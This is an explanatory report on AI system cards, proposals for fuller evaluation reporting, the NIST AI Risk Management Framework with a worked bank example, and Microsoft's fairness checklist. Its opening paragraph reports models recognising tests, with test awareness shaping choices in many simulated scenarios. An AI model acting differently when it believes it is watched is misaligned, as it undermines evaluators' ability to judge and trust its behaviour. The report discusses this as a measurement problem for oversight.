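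Some test results are hard to interpret because the models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during simulated scenarios and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of them, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the model would behave worse in ordinary use, or by how much.

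Google, Meta and xAI have used other formats. Google divides the material between model cards and separate safety documents, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, the separate document covered dangerous-capability tests in more detail than the model card did. Google has also restricted access because of hacking ability. Only vetted defenders can use Google's Flash Cyber model, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum Group.

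Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a model card that described tests for weapons, child safety and cyberattacks but gave no scores. Llama 4 is an open-weight model, so anybody can download it, alter it and build a product without Meta's filters. Meta could describe its own safeguards, but no system card could cover every system that others would build. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also calls its documents model cards, though they include tests of dishonesty and of knowledge useful for making weapons.

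### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, though it described the model as its most intelligent. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish a card when the model became generally available. The card appeared on 16 April, and critics said it lacked detail.

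Google's "experimental" label described its plans for the model, but the public could already use it. During those three weeks, users had to take the company's word for the safety tests.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model and would not get a separate one. The voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made at the White House in 2023 gave this explanation some support. They called for reports only on models more powerful than the existing frontier, and OpenAI had other models that outperformed GPT-4.1. Critics replied that the new model was still a marked improvement on some tasks, and that developers can choose when to report if they alone decide what counts as "frontier".

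xAI took longer than Google. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and dated the model card 20 August, six weeks later.

The companies have since begun publishing more promptly. In May 2025 OpenAI opened a web page of safety scores that included GPT-4.1. It now publishes its system cards on a dedicated site, where its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the same date as the launch and a log of later changes. In November 2025 Google and xAI published the model cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 on the day each model was released. California and the European Union have also introduced disclosure duties for the largest developers, so publication is no longer purely voluntary.

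A card published on time may still change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and the company corrected it two days later. Charts in three sections had been labelled Mythos instead of Fable, and the text on another test had given the wrong effort setting for the model. The changelog makes these corrections easy to find, but anyone who relied on the first version was misinformed about which product some results described.

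### Why two cards are hard to compare

Developers use different scales for risk. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated the model "High" for AI self-improvement. Anthropic described the risk from Mythos 5.1 in automated AI research as "low". OpenAI was rating a capability against its own threshold, while Anthropic was rating a risk after considering how the model compared with the company's own researchers. The ratings therefore don't show that OpenAI's model was much better at AI research, and neither company publishes a conversion between the two scales.

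Even scores on the same benchmark may be for different products. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, but different safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that their scores differ by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Safeguards against hacking had interfered with unrelated tasks. A buyer who read the higher score but bought the public version would get a less capable product than the one tested.

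The safeguards can also remove tasks from the comparison. Fable passes some requests to a weaker fallback model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI noted that Fable's figures excluded nine tasks that had used the fallback.

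The effect of such an omission depends on the size of the test. For example, if nine tasks are removed from a hypothetical test of 100 and a model completes 60 of the remaining 91, it scores 65.9%. Its score would be 60% if the nine counted as failures and 69% if they counted as successes. This nine-point range is larger than the lead that OpenAI reported.

Cards also differ in which version the developer tests. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model during training and keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which helps show the worst the model could do. Its tests of Mythos 5.1 used the final snapshot unless the card states otherwise. The same card describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none, probably because the tests left out the filters that vetted customers encounter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus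 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests least often of the models the company evaluated as agents. Anthropic ran those tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the result applies to the model alone and does not give the finished product's refusal rate.

Finally, a developer rarely tests its competitors' models under the same conditions as its own. Anthropic takes most of the figures for competitors' models in the Fable 5.1 card from the competitors' publications or from public leaderboards. A row of a table may therefore combine results from tests that different people ran with different prompts, time limits and tools.

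*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measures how often necessary details are missing from about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the sources omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Where a developer and an outside party both reported a result, the outside parties provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers provided none.

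Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so readers usually had nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported scores for the same pair, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That rate comes from a small minority of pairs and may not hold for the rest, but it is high enough that a lead of a few points on one card over another is weak evidence that one model is better.

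### Three proposals for fuller reporting

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary that a developer would publish with each general-purpose model. The researchers reviewed 68 papers on how AI tests are reported and concluded that the model card, though adaptable, has no instruction to connect each ability with the benchmark, metric and prompt behind the score. It also has no dedicated place for safety tests.

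On an EvalCard, the developer would list:

- the kinds of input and output tested, such as text or images, and the languages tested
- for each ability, the benchmark, the metric, the score and the way the testers prompted the model
- the results of safety tests in the same form
- any outside risk assessment, with the assessor's name and a link to the findings.

The researchers filled in sample cards from published information. Their card for OLMo 2, a small open model, gives a score of 85.1 on a set of school mathematics problems. It also specifies that the testers showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, which is enough detail for another laboratory to try to repeat the test. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, lists 63 languages but gives no metric for six of its 11 benchmarks and no safety results. Neither card includes an outside assessment.

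These blanks are useful to readers, although "N.A." can mean that nobody ran the test, that the developer did not publish the result or that the question does not apply. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to provide a form for challenging claims, name the team that will respond and publish deadlines for its decisions. A buyer who failed to reproduce a score could then use the form to challenge it.

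Reuel and colleagues doubt that developers will fill in another form. Their Evaluation Cards draw on results and benchmark descriptions that others have published, and software arranges them in a common record. Ideally, a developer would publish the purpose of each test, the prompts and settings, and any checks for test questions that had leaked into the training data. But the system accepts incomplete records and marks what is missing.

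The common record also replaces a benchmark's name with a path of up to five levels. For example, the path for a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on a mathematics benchmark starts with a collection of 500 problems, narrows to its advanced questions and ends with accuracy as the metric. Two scores with different paths measure different things, even if both developers call the benchmark "MATH". Automatic collection saves developers the paperwork, but it cannot recover a setting that nobody published. By the researchers' measure, the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that their scheme calls for.

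In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose a "Hazard-Aware System Card" that developers would keep up to date after release. It would describe the system and its intended use, the model and the origin of its data, the test results, and the known limits and biases. Developers would also record security and safety flaws, including those they had fixed.

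Software companies identify security flaws by numbers in a public catalogue called CVE, so customers can look up whether their version is affected. The proposal would extend this to safety by giving each hazard an AI Safety Hazard number. If someone found a prompt that made a medical chatbot recommend dangerous doses, the hazard would get a number, and a hospital could check whether its version included the repair. This would help buyers more than a changelog that records corrections to the document. But it would depend on developers admitting flaws they might prefer to fix quietly.

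The three proposals would tell readers more about a developer's tests, but not whether its risk thresholds are sensible. Companies set those thresholds in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which specify the protections that dangerous abilities require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025 and found that outsiders had done little to assess them. A system card can therefore report accurately that a model stayed below a threshold that nobody outside the company has examined. Outside reviewers can reach a different view from the developer's. For example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately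 supported its conclusion.

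## How the NIST AI Risk Management Framework works

NIST wrote its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, so it applies to a hospital that buys software as well as to the company that sells it. A system card, by contrast, covers one developer's product. The framework has two parts. The first explains what risk is and what makes an AI system trustworthy, and the second, called the Core, lists outcomes that an organisation should aim for. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. This lets almost anyone use the framework, but it also means that two organisations can follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same system.

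### Risk and trustworthiness

NIST defines risk as a combined measure of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives the wrong visiting hours in one of every 50 conversations and recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 50,000. The visiting-hours error is a thousand times as common, but the hospital would probably fix the dosing error first. NIST gives no formula for combining likelihood and seriousness, and seriousness is often harder to quantify.

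The consequences can be good as well as bad, and they can affect people who never use the system. NIST also warns that an organisation may be unable to measure a risk properly. A supplier may not reveal how it tested its product. A system may behave differently in daily use than in the laboratory, and its risks may grow as it changes. If AI replaces human work, the organisation needs to compare it with how well people did the job, which is hard because people and machines do tasks differently. NIST stresses that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is low.

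The framework describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The table applies each to a model that helps a bank decide who gets a loan.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Question about the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing it | Do the scores predict who will repay? |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Could a wrong decision cost somebody their home? |
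| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events | Could an intruder alter the scores? |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system, and somebody answers for it | Can applicants find out that the bank used a model? |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can understand how it works and what its output means | Can the bank explain a rejection? |
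| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's control over information about themselves | Does the model infer facts that applicants kept private? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation deals with discrimination and other harmful bias | Do approval rates differ between groups, and why? |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, since a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy. It also expects the characteristics to conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when data is scarce, which may in turn affect fairness. An analyst can measure such a trade-off, but the choice depends on the values of the people making it.

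NIST distinguishes between systemic bias in institutions and society, statistical bias in data and algorithms, and human bias in how people interpret a system's output. All three can occur without any intent to discriminate. A system whose predictions are balanced across demographic groups can still be unfair if people with disabilities cannot use it.

### The four functions

NIST groups the outcomes in the Core under four functions. It divides each function into categories and each category into subcategories. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) counts 72 subcategories in total.

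| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and a culture for managing risk | 6 | 19 | GOVERN 1.6: keep an inventory of AI systems |
| Map | Describes the system, its setting and the people it may affect | 5 | 18 | MAP 2.2: record the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will oversee its output |
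| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 | MEASURE 2.11: evaluate fairness and bias, and record the results |
| Manage | Decides how to respond to the risks, and acts when something goes wrong | 4 | 13 | MANAGE 2.4: be able to switch off a system that departs from its intended use |

The Govern function applies to the whole organisation. Its subcategories include staff training, safe retirement of old systems, and plans for the failure of a high-risk system bought from an outside supplier. GOVERN 2.3 makes senior executives responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI.

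The other three functions can apply to one system at a time. Under Map, the organisation records the system's purpose, its expected users, the relevant laws, and the likely benefits and costs, including non-financial ones. NIST expects the organisation to know enough by the end of Map to make a first decision about whether to go ahead. This is a useful point to decide, because the organisation has less to lose by rejecting a system it has not yet built or bought.

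The framework's largest category is in the Measure function and has 13 subcategories, mostly about the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Under Measure, the organisation should also record any risks that it cannot or will not measure. MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments that involve internal experts who did not build the system, independent assessors, or both, so a company can satisfy it without an outside auditor.

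Under Manage, the organisation can reduce a risk, transfer it (through insurance, for example), avoid it by dropping the system, or accept it. It should also record the risks that remain and plan how to respond to failures.

NIST suggests that most users start with Govern, move to Map, and then continue to Measure or Manage. They can work in another order, repeat steps, or choose only some of the subcategories. NIST states that the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist".

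The subcategories describe results and leave the method open. Under MAP 1.5, for example, an organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate and documents the decision. A bank could meet this subcategory with a one-line memo or a long study drawing on interviews with borrowers.

### The Playbook and profiles

The Playbook, an online companion to the framework, gives more practical help. For each subcategory, it has a short explanation, suggested actions, questions to answer in the organisation's records and further reading. Under MEASURE 2.11, for instance, NIST suggests identifying which groups a system might harm, including people who belong to more than one group, and then choosing suitable measures of fairness. Organisations can use parts of this material to write their own guidance. NIST accepts comments at any time and planned to review them twice a year.

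A profile adapts the framework to a particular use, sector or technology. A company might write one for hiring software that reflects its own legal duties, resources and tolerance for risk. It can also write one profile of its current practices and another of the practices it wants, then compare them to find the gaps. A bank might discover that its inventory covers only half of its AI systems.

On 26 July 2024, NIST released a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The profile covers twelve risks that this technology creates or makes worse.

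| Risk in the Generative AI Profile | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or tools for making such weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that the system presents with confidence, often called hallucination |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime |
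| Data privacy | Leaks of personal information, or correct guesses about it |
| Environmental impacts | Energy and other resources used to train and run models |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups, and output that becomes too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | People who rely on a system too much, grow attached to it or reject it without good reason |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and deliberate disinformation on a large scale |
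| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic sexual images of children, and intimate images made without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has traced or checked properly |

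The profile proposes more than 200 actions, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), a comparison of the AI RMF with the EU's AI Act and an international standard. Each action has a code that shows which subcategory of the original framework it belongs to. GV-1.1-001, for example, is the first action under GOVERN 1.1, the subcategory on legal requirements. Organisations that take this action make sure their use of generative AI complies with the law, including privacy and copyright law.

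NIST also labels each action with the risks it addresses. For example, GV-1.1-001 has labels for data privacy, harmful bias and intellectual property. Risk managers can read all the actions under a subcategory such as GOVERN 1.1, or search all four functions for a label such as confabulation (false answers). For each subcategory it covers, the profile lists the kinds of work involved, such as design or testing. It omits some subcategories, so users still need the original framework and the Playbook.

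The profile is therefore more specific than the framework, but it contains no general pass marks, so a company can carry out an action and decide for itself whether the result is good enough.

### A bank applies the framework to credit scoring

For example, a US bank might plan to use a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan and recommend whether to approve or reject each one. The bank would work through many subcategories, but one from each function is enough to show how the bank reaches a decision.

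**GOVERN 1.3** covers how the organisation decides how much risk management a system needs. The bank requires its strictest review for any model that affects who gets a loan. Staff who did not build the model test it, and an executive signs the final decision. A program that sorts internal mail gets a much shorter review.

Bank supervisors in the United States take a similar approach. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework to help its examiners review banks' use of AI. OCC (2026) suggests that controls could be stricter where a failure would have worse consequences, even if the technology is simple. It does not require banks to set a separate limit on AI risk, so this bank can put its limit in its existing credit policy. The guidance deals mainly with generative AI and autonomous agents. The principles in an OCC bulletin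 on model risk apply to conventional scoring models.

**MAP 1.5** concerns the organisation's tolerance for risk. The bank decides to compare the approval rates of two groups of applicants:

approval-rate ratio = approval rate of the group with the lower rate ÷ approval rate of the group with the higher rate

A ratio of 1 means that the bank approves both groups equally often. The bank writes in its policy that it will accept a ratio of 0.80 or more. US guidelines on hiring include the same figure as a rule of thumb, but NIST does not recommend it or any other number.

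**MEASURE 2.11** covers evaluating fairness and bias. The bank runs the model on 1,000 past applicants from each group. The model approves 600 people in group A, or 60%, and 510 in group B, or 51%. The ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's is 0.51 ÷ 0.60 = 0.85.

Under **MANAGE 1.1**, the organisation decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to go ahead with it. The bank approves the model because its result of 0.85 is above the required 0.80 and it has met the bank's other requirements.

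A second bank tests the same model on the same applicants, but it has set its limit at 0.95.

| Subcategory | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.3: level of scrutiny | Strictest review | Strictest review |
| MAP 1.5: lowest ratio it will accept | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| MEASURE 2.11: ratio in the test | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| MANAGE 1.1: decision | Use the model | Revise or reject the model |

Both banks followed the framework, but only one accepts the model. If group A's approval rate stayed at 60%, the first bank would accept the model with as few as 480 approvals in group B, while the second would require at least 570.

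With 1,000 applicants in each group, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 0.79 to 0.92, so the true ratio could be slightly below the first bank's limit of 0.80. NIST also leaves it to the bank to decide whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the lower end of the interval. A test with 10,000 applicants in each group and the same approval rates would narrow the interval to about 0.83 to 0.87. The second bank would reject the model with either sample size, because both intervals lie entirely below 0.95.

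The measure itself is also open to argument, because an approval-rate ratio does not account for whether applicants could repay. The banks could instead compare approval rates among people who would have repaid, which is close to the idea of equality of opportunity in the original model cards paper. But a bank does not normally find out whether someone it rejected would have repaid.

### Who should set the limit?

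NIST has good reasons for not requiring a specific number. The framework has to serve banks, hospitals, schools and software companies, and an approval-rate ratio is irrelevant to a system that detects pipeline leaks. There is also little agreement on how to measure many AI risks. NIST warns that people can game or oversimplify metrics, so if it required a single number, organisations might focus on improving that number without making their systems fairer.

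Stricter rules still apply under the framework. NIST tells organisations to follow existing laws and industry standards, and to define a reasonable risk tolerance themselves where no such guidance exists. A bank that stays within its own limit can still break a law against discrimination. The framework also allows an organisation to be more cautious than its competitors, as the second bank was.

The main objection is that an organisation sets its own tolerance for risks that fall partly on other people. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk" to achieve its objectives. In lending, a person whom the model wrongly rejects bears much of that risk but had no say when the bank chose 0.80. NIST recognises that the remaining risk directly affects users and communities. GOVERN 5.1 calls for policies to collect and consider feedback from people outside the development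 team, but the bank still decides how much weight to give it.

A bank could also run the test first, see a ratio of 0.85, and then set its limit at 0.80. Its records might look the same as those of a bank that chose the limit in advance. NIST wants organisations to document their tolerance, but documentation without a reliable date does little to prevent this.

If a system presents unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already happening, NIST says that organisations should safely halt development and deployment until they can manage those risks. In most cases, though, the organisation itself decides whether the risks are unacceptable. NIST also accepts that a risk management framework may not yet suit some settings, because nobody has settled how much risk is tolerable there.

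The EU's AI Act takes much of this decision away from the company. Dhiman contrasts the Act's list-based idea of risk with NIST's contextual one. Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a bank cannot avoid that classification simply by recording a high risk tolerance. But critics quoted in Dhiman's comparison argue that a list drawn up in advance can be wrong about the danger of a particular system, which NIST's approach can better take into account.

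On balance, the flexibility makes sense in general guidance, but it gives outsiders little reason to trust a particular result. A regulator or business customer could keep most of the flexibility's benefits by asking the bank what limit it set, when and why. The bank could still choose 0.80, but it would have to defend that choice to the regulator or customer.

### A simulated test of the framework

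In 2023, NIST left the question of whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy to future work. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) examined the narrower question of whether people in different jobs could use the framework's language to make useful decisions about lending. An institute funded jointly by NIST and the US National Science Foundation supported the work.

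The study used a language model, GPT-5.5, in place of bank employees, and another language-model step scored its responses. The results therefore show how language models wrote and judged imaginary decisions, which may differ from decisions in a real bank.

The simulated staff had four roles: an executive in charge of the whole enterprise, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager, and a system owner who dealt with the AI system directly. Each staff member dealt with either a scoring model like the one in the two banks or a language-model assistant that helped underwriters, the employees who assess loan applications.

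The researchers gave every role three difficult situations for each system:

- a borderline rejection with a weak justification
- an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group, with no clear cause and nobody clearly responsible
- staff who had drifted away from the intended way of working and relied on the system too much.

GPT-5.5 produced five responses to each of the 24 combinations, 120 in total. Its instructions included the text of the framework, and it had to describe what it would do, who had the authority to act, how this related to risk and what the limits were.

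The scoring distinguished between tasks, governance value and risk reduction. A plan to write a report or hold a meeting was only a task. A plan had governance value only if it helped the organisation do something such as notice a problem, make a better decision or correct a mistake. It counted as plausible risk reduction only if the response also explained how the action would make harm less likely or less serious.

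| Result | Scoring model | Language-model assistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Translated the framework into local tasks | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Produced governance value | 27 | 30 | 57 |
| Produced plausible risk reduction | 17 | 5 | 22 |

All 120 responses also received full marks for understanding the role and for identifying who was responsible for what. Simons and Broniatowski acknowledge that these scores were probably too optimistic, because the simulated staff knew unusually well how their organisation worked. Real employees may not know who can approve a change, or may disagree about it.

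Governance value depended heavily on the role. All 30 responses from the enterprise executive achieved it, compared with 18 from the line executive, six from the middle manager and three from the system owner. The researchers attribute the difference to authority. A system owner may see that underwriters accept the assistant's suggestions too readily but have no power to stop them from using the assistant, while an executive who has that power may never hear about the problem.

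The two systems produced similar governance value but differed much more in risk reduction. With a scoring model, staff can adjust the cut-off score, check error rates and compare results between groups. An assistant can influence a decision in less visible ways, for example by drawing an underwriter's attention to one fact and away from another. In that case, changing how people work with the assistant may be more important than correcting the model.

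The researchers scored how well the framework fitted each system as people actually used it. All 60 responses about the scoring model received full marks for fit, but only 33 of the 60 about the assistant did. Of the other 27 responses about the assistant, 19 produced governance value, but none of those 19 produced plausible risk reduction.

Results also varied by situation. The apparent disparity led to governance value in 28 of 40 responses, perhaps because lenders already have legal and compliance procedures for it. The drift in working practices did so in only 13 of 40. When that drift involved the assistant, the simulated staff could describe the problem but found no convincing way to correct it. Of those 20 responses, 16 had a full fit, but none produced plausible risk reduction.

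Some of these results follow partly from the study's design. A response could earn full marks for governance value only if it connected the work to someone with the authority to act, and the enterprise executive had that authority from the start. Simons and Broniatowski warn against concluding that executives reasoned better. They also defined risk reduction as a step beyond governance value, which helps explain why no response achieved risk reduction without governance value.

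The difference in risk reduction between the two systems, 17 of 60 against 5 of 60, is unlikely to be due to chance within the simulation, but real banks might not show the same difference. The study also had no comparison group that worked without the framework, so it cannot show whether the framework helped. The researchers add that they studied one industry and two simplified systems, and that nobody has validated their scoring method. They want to repeat the test with human participants and several raters.

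For now, the study is most useful for suggesting where the framework may fail. Based on these possible failures, Simons and Broniatowski recommend that NIST's Playbook specify, for each activity, which decision it should improve, who will interpret the findings, who has the authority to act and what they can change. They also want separate guidance for systems whose risks come mainly from the way people use them. These additions would make sense even if real staff did better than the simulated ones, because an organization can meet the framework's subcategories without anybody tracing a problem from the person who notices it to the person who can fix it.

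### Where the revision stands

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. NIST says on its AI resource centre's website that it is revising version 1.0 following that plan. In August 2026 NIST still described the new version there as in progress.

The instruction most clearly applies to GOVERN 3 in the Core, which gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing AI risks. One of its subcategories calls for a diverse team to inform decisions, and MAP 1.2 also mentions demographic diversity. NIST's summary of the instruction does not mention fairness or bias testing, so MEASURE 2.11 might stay the same, though nobody can be sure until NIST publishes the new text.

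NIST's own pages refer to version 1.0 and a revision in progress, and they list no version 2.0. Several websites have nevertheless reported that the new edition is already out, including AI Security Wire, whose *NIST Publishes AI RMF 2.0 with New Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning* describes major additions on security. Despite its title, *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for risk managers, states that no version 1.1 had appeared by March 2026. Under NIST's numbering system, a minor revision would become 1.1 and only a major one 2.0. A supplier that claims to follow "AI RMF 2.0" should therefore explain which document it means.

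On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a new framework profile on critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water services. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, describe a profile that would help operators choose risk management practices and tell their suppliers what they need. In a power station, for example, an AI system may have to behave predictably, keep working in a reduced form after a fault, and shut down safely if it cannot continue. NIST sets out aims in the note and asks for suggestions, but the note does not yet contain the profile's recommended practices.

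NIST issued two related drafts in the summer of 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the first, a four-stage method for organisations to design their own AI tests. This could help address the criticism in the audit-tool survey that the framework contains little about specific techniques. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the second, which contains guidance and templates for public documentation about AI. NIST plans to pass a later version of this second draft to a standards body.

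An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence", and NIST is updating its communications to match. The OCC already uses the term in its guidance for examiners, where it covers everything the law previously called artificial intelligence, not only machines more capable than people. The NIST team responsible for the framework still uses the name "AI RMF".

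## Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist

Microsoft's checklist covers only fairness, which is one of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Users of the checklist decide what result is good enough, as do users of the AI RMF.

### What the checklist contains

The six-page *AI Fairness Checklist*, by Madaio and colleagues, opens with advice for the team. It warns that no single definition of fairness suits every use of AI, and that nobody can remove all bias from a system. It also lists five kinds of harm: a system can distribute opportunities or information unfairly, work worse for some people than for others, reinforce stereotypes, insult people, or show too many or too few members of a group. The people at risk may never use the system, and may not belong to a group that discrimination law protects.

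The checklist has 25 numbered items in six stages. For each stage, Madaio and colleagues suggest meetings at which a team could go through the items.

| Stage | When a team might use it | Example of an item |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | First meetings about the idea | 1.1: consider whether the system should exist and whether it should use AI |
| Define | Reviews of the specification and design | 2.3: define fairness criteria and how far the system may deviate from them |
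| Prototype | Code reviews, decisions on whether to continue | 3.4: test with diverse users and break down the results by group |
| Build | Code reviews, reviews of the finished product | 4.3: assess the production system against the fairness criteria |
| Launch | Last review before release | 5.3: set up a process for deciding when to withdraw the system |
| Evolve | Regular product reviews | 6.1: watch for groups of people whom the team did not expect to affect |

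Suppose a team is building software that ranks job applications. In the Envision stage, it would list the people affected, including applicants and recruiters, and consider whether any of them would rather the software did not exist. In the Define stage, it might decide that qualified applicants should have a similar chance of reaching the shortlist whether or not they have taken a career break, and set the largest gap it will accept between the two groups. It would then measure that gap on the prototype. Item 3.4 calls for tests with users even if the gap is within the limit, because the team may have overlooked a different harm. For example, blind applicants might be unable to complete the form.

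Under the checklist, a team that finds a potential harm should revise the system. If it cannot, it should document why, plan for the consequences and consider stopping development. Because the team only has to consider stopping, it can complete the item by discussing cancellation briefly and then continuing.

The checklist has no points or pass mark. Teams may add, change or remove items, and Madaio and colleagues state that completing them "will not guarantee fairness". They suggest that teams write documentation with outside readers in mind, including regulators. For the Prototype stage, they recommend a datasheet for the data and a model card for each model, which would give outsiders more to read than the completed checklist.

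### How practitioners helped to design it

By 2020, many organisations had published principles for ethical AI, and some had produced checklists to put them into practice. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020) found that most of these checklists consisted of yes-or-no questions, and that few seemed to have been designed with the people who would use them. Madaio, Stark and two colleagues, all at Microsoft Research (Madaio as an intern), recruited 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, including 15 product or program managers and 13 data scientists or machine learning engineers. Between them, the participants worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects in fields such as healthcare, finance and education.

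The researchers began with 14 interviews about how people dealt with fairness at work and what they would want from a checklist. They showed these participants a surgical checklist but no AI checklist. Meanwhile, they drafted their own AI checklist from existing checklists and research. In eight workshops, 19 participants put notes on items they would change and stuck coloured dots on items they would find especially easy or hard. The researchers revised the draft and repeated the exercise with 21 participants in 19 more workshops. They also showed this group storyboards of how a checklist might succeed or fail in a company, then revised the draft again.

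Most of the fairness work participants described was informal. One said an engineer would occasionally spot a problem, talk it over with colleagues and find a fix. Problems also came to light because two people happened to sit near each other or meet in a hallway. The work depended on individuals who cared about it. One described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel", and others feared that raising concerns would hurt their careers. Another said, "I get paid to go fast", and explained that competitors worked to a weekly schedule.

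Many participants liked the idea of a checklist because it would make fairness an official task. One explained that when a team runs out of time, it first drops whatever is not part of the official process. Written steps might also let a junior employee raise a problem without seeming to cause trouble. Participants had seen a similar change with accessibility (making products usable by disabled people). One said that teams now delay releases over accessibility problems, which they once refused to do.

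The researchers recruited participants through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so the participants probably cared more about fairness than their colleagues did. If even they had few formal procedures, teams without such an advocate were probably doing less.

### The fear of box-ticking

Several participants worried that teams would complete the items superficially and conclude that their system was fair. One remembered people wrongly believing that ticking off security checklists made them safe. Another said that teams could easily game any item with a numerical target. Product managers had a particular reason to do so, since their employers often rewarded them for appearing to have done the right thing.

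Madaio and colleagues replied that a fairness checklist should start discussions that might not otherwise happen, so they used verbs such as "scrutinize" and had teams define their own fairness criteria. They argued that, in addition to careful wording, teams would need to fit the items into existing meetings, and senior managers would need to make fairness a priority and provide time for it.

This addresses only part of the worry, because open questions are harder to game than numerical targets but easier to answer vaguely. A team could write "We discussed possible harms" after spending an afternoon with disabled applicants or two minutes on the subject at the end of a meeting.

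Some participants also wanted the kind of measurement that others feared. One manager imagined showing a vice-president a quarterly list of product managers, each rated green, yellow or red on fairness. Such a list could get a struggling team help, but it would also give every manager a reason to improve their rating without making their product fairer. Madaio and colleagues reported both views without resolving the conflict.

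Participants expected the checklist items on consulting affected people and on monitoring fairness after launch to be especially difficult. Most thought they lacked the resources or methods to consult a wide range of people. A researcher working on software that predicts crime, for example, might consult the police who will use it but not the communities they patrol. After launch, teams tended to monitor speed and revenue but not fairness, even if they had tested for fairness beforehand. The researchers kept both kinds of item in the checklist, partly to encourage companies to change, and called for better methods.

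The study is good evidence of what these practitioners wanted from a checklist. It did not test whether using one led to fairer systems, which the researchers hoped to explore through pilot studies.

### How teams choose what to test

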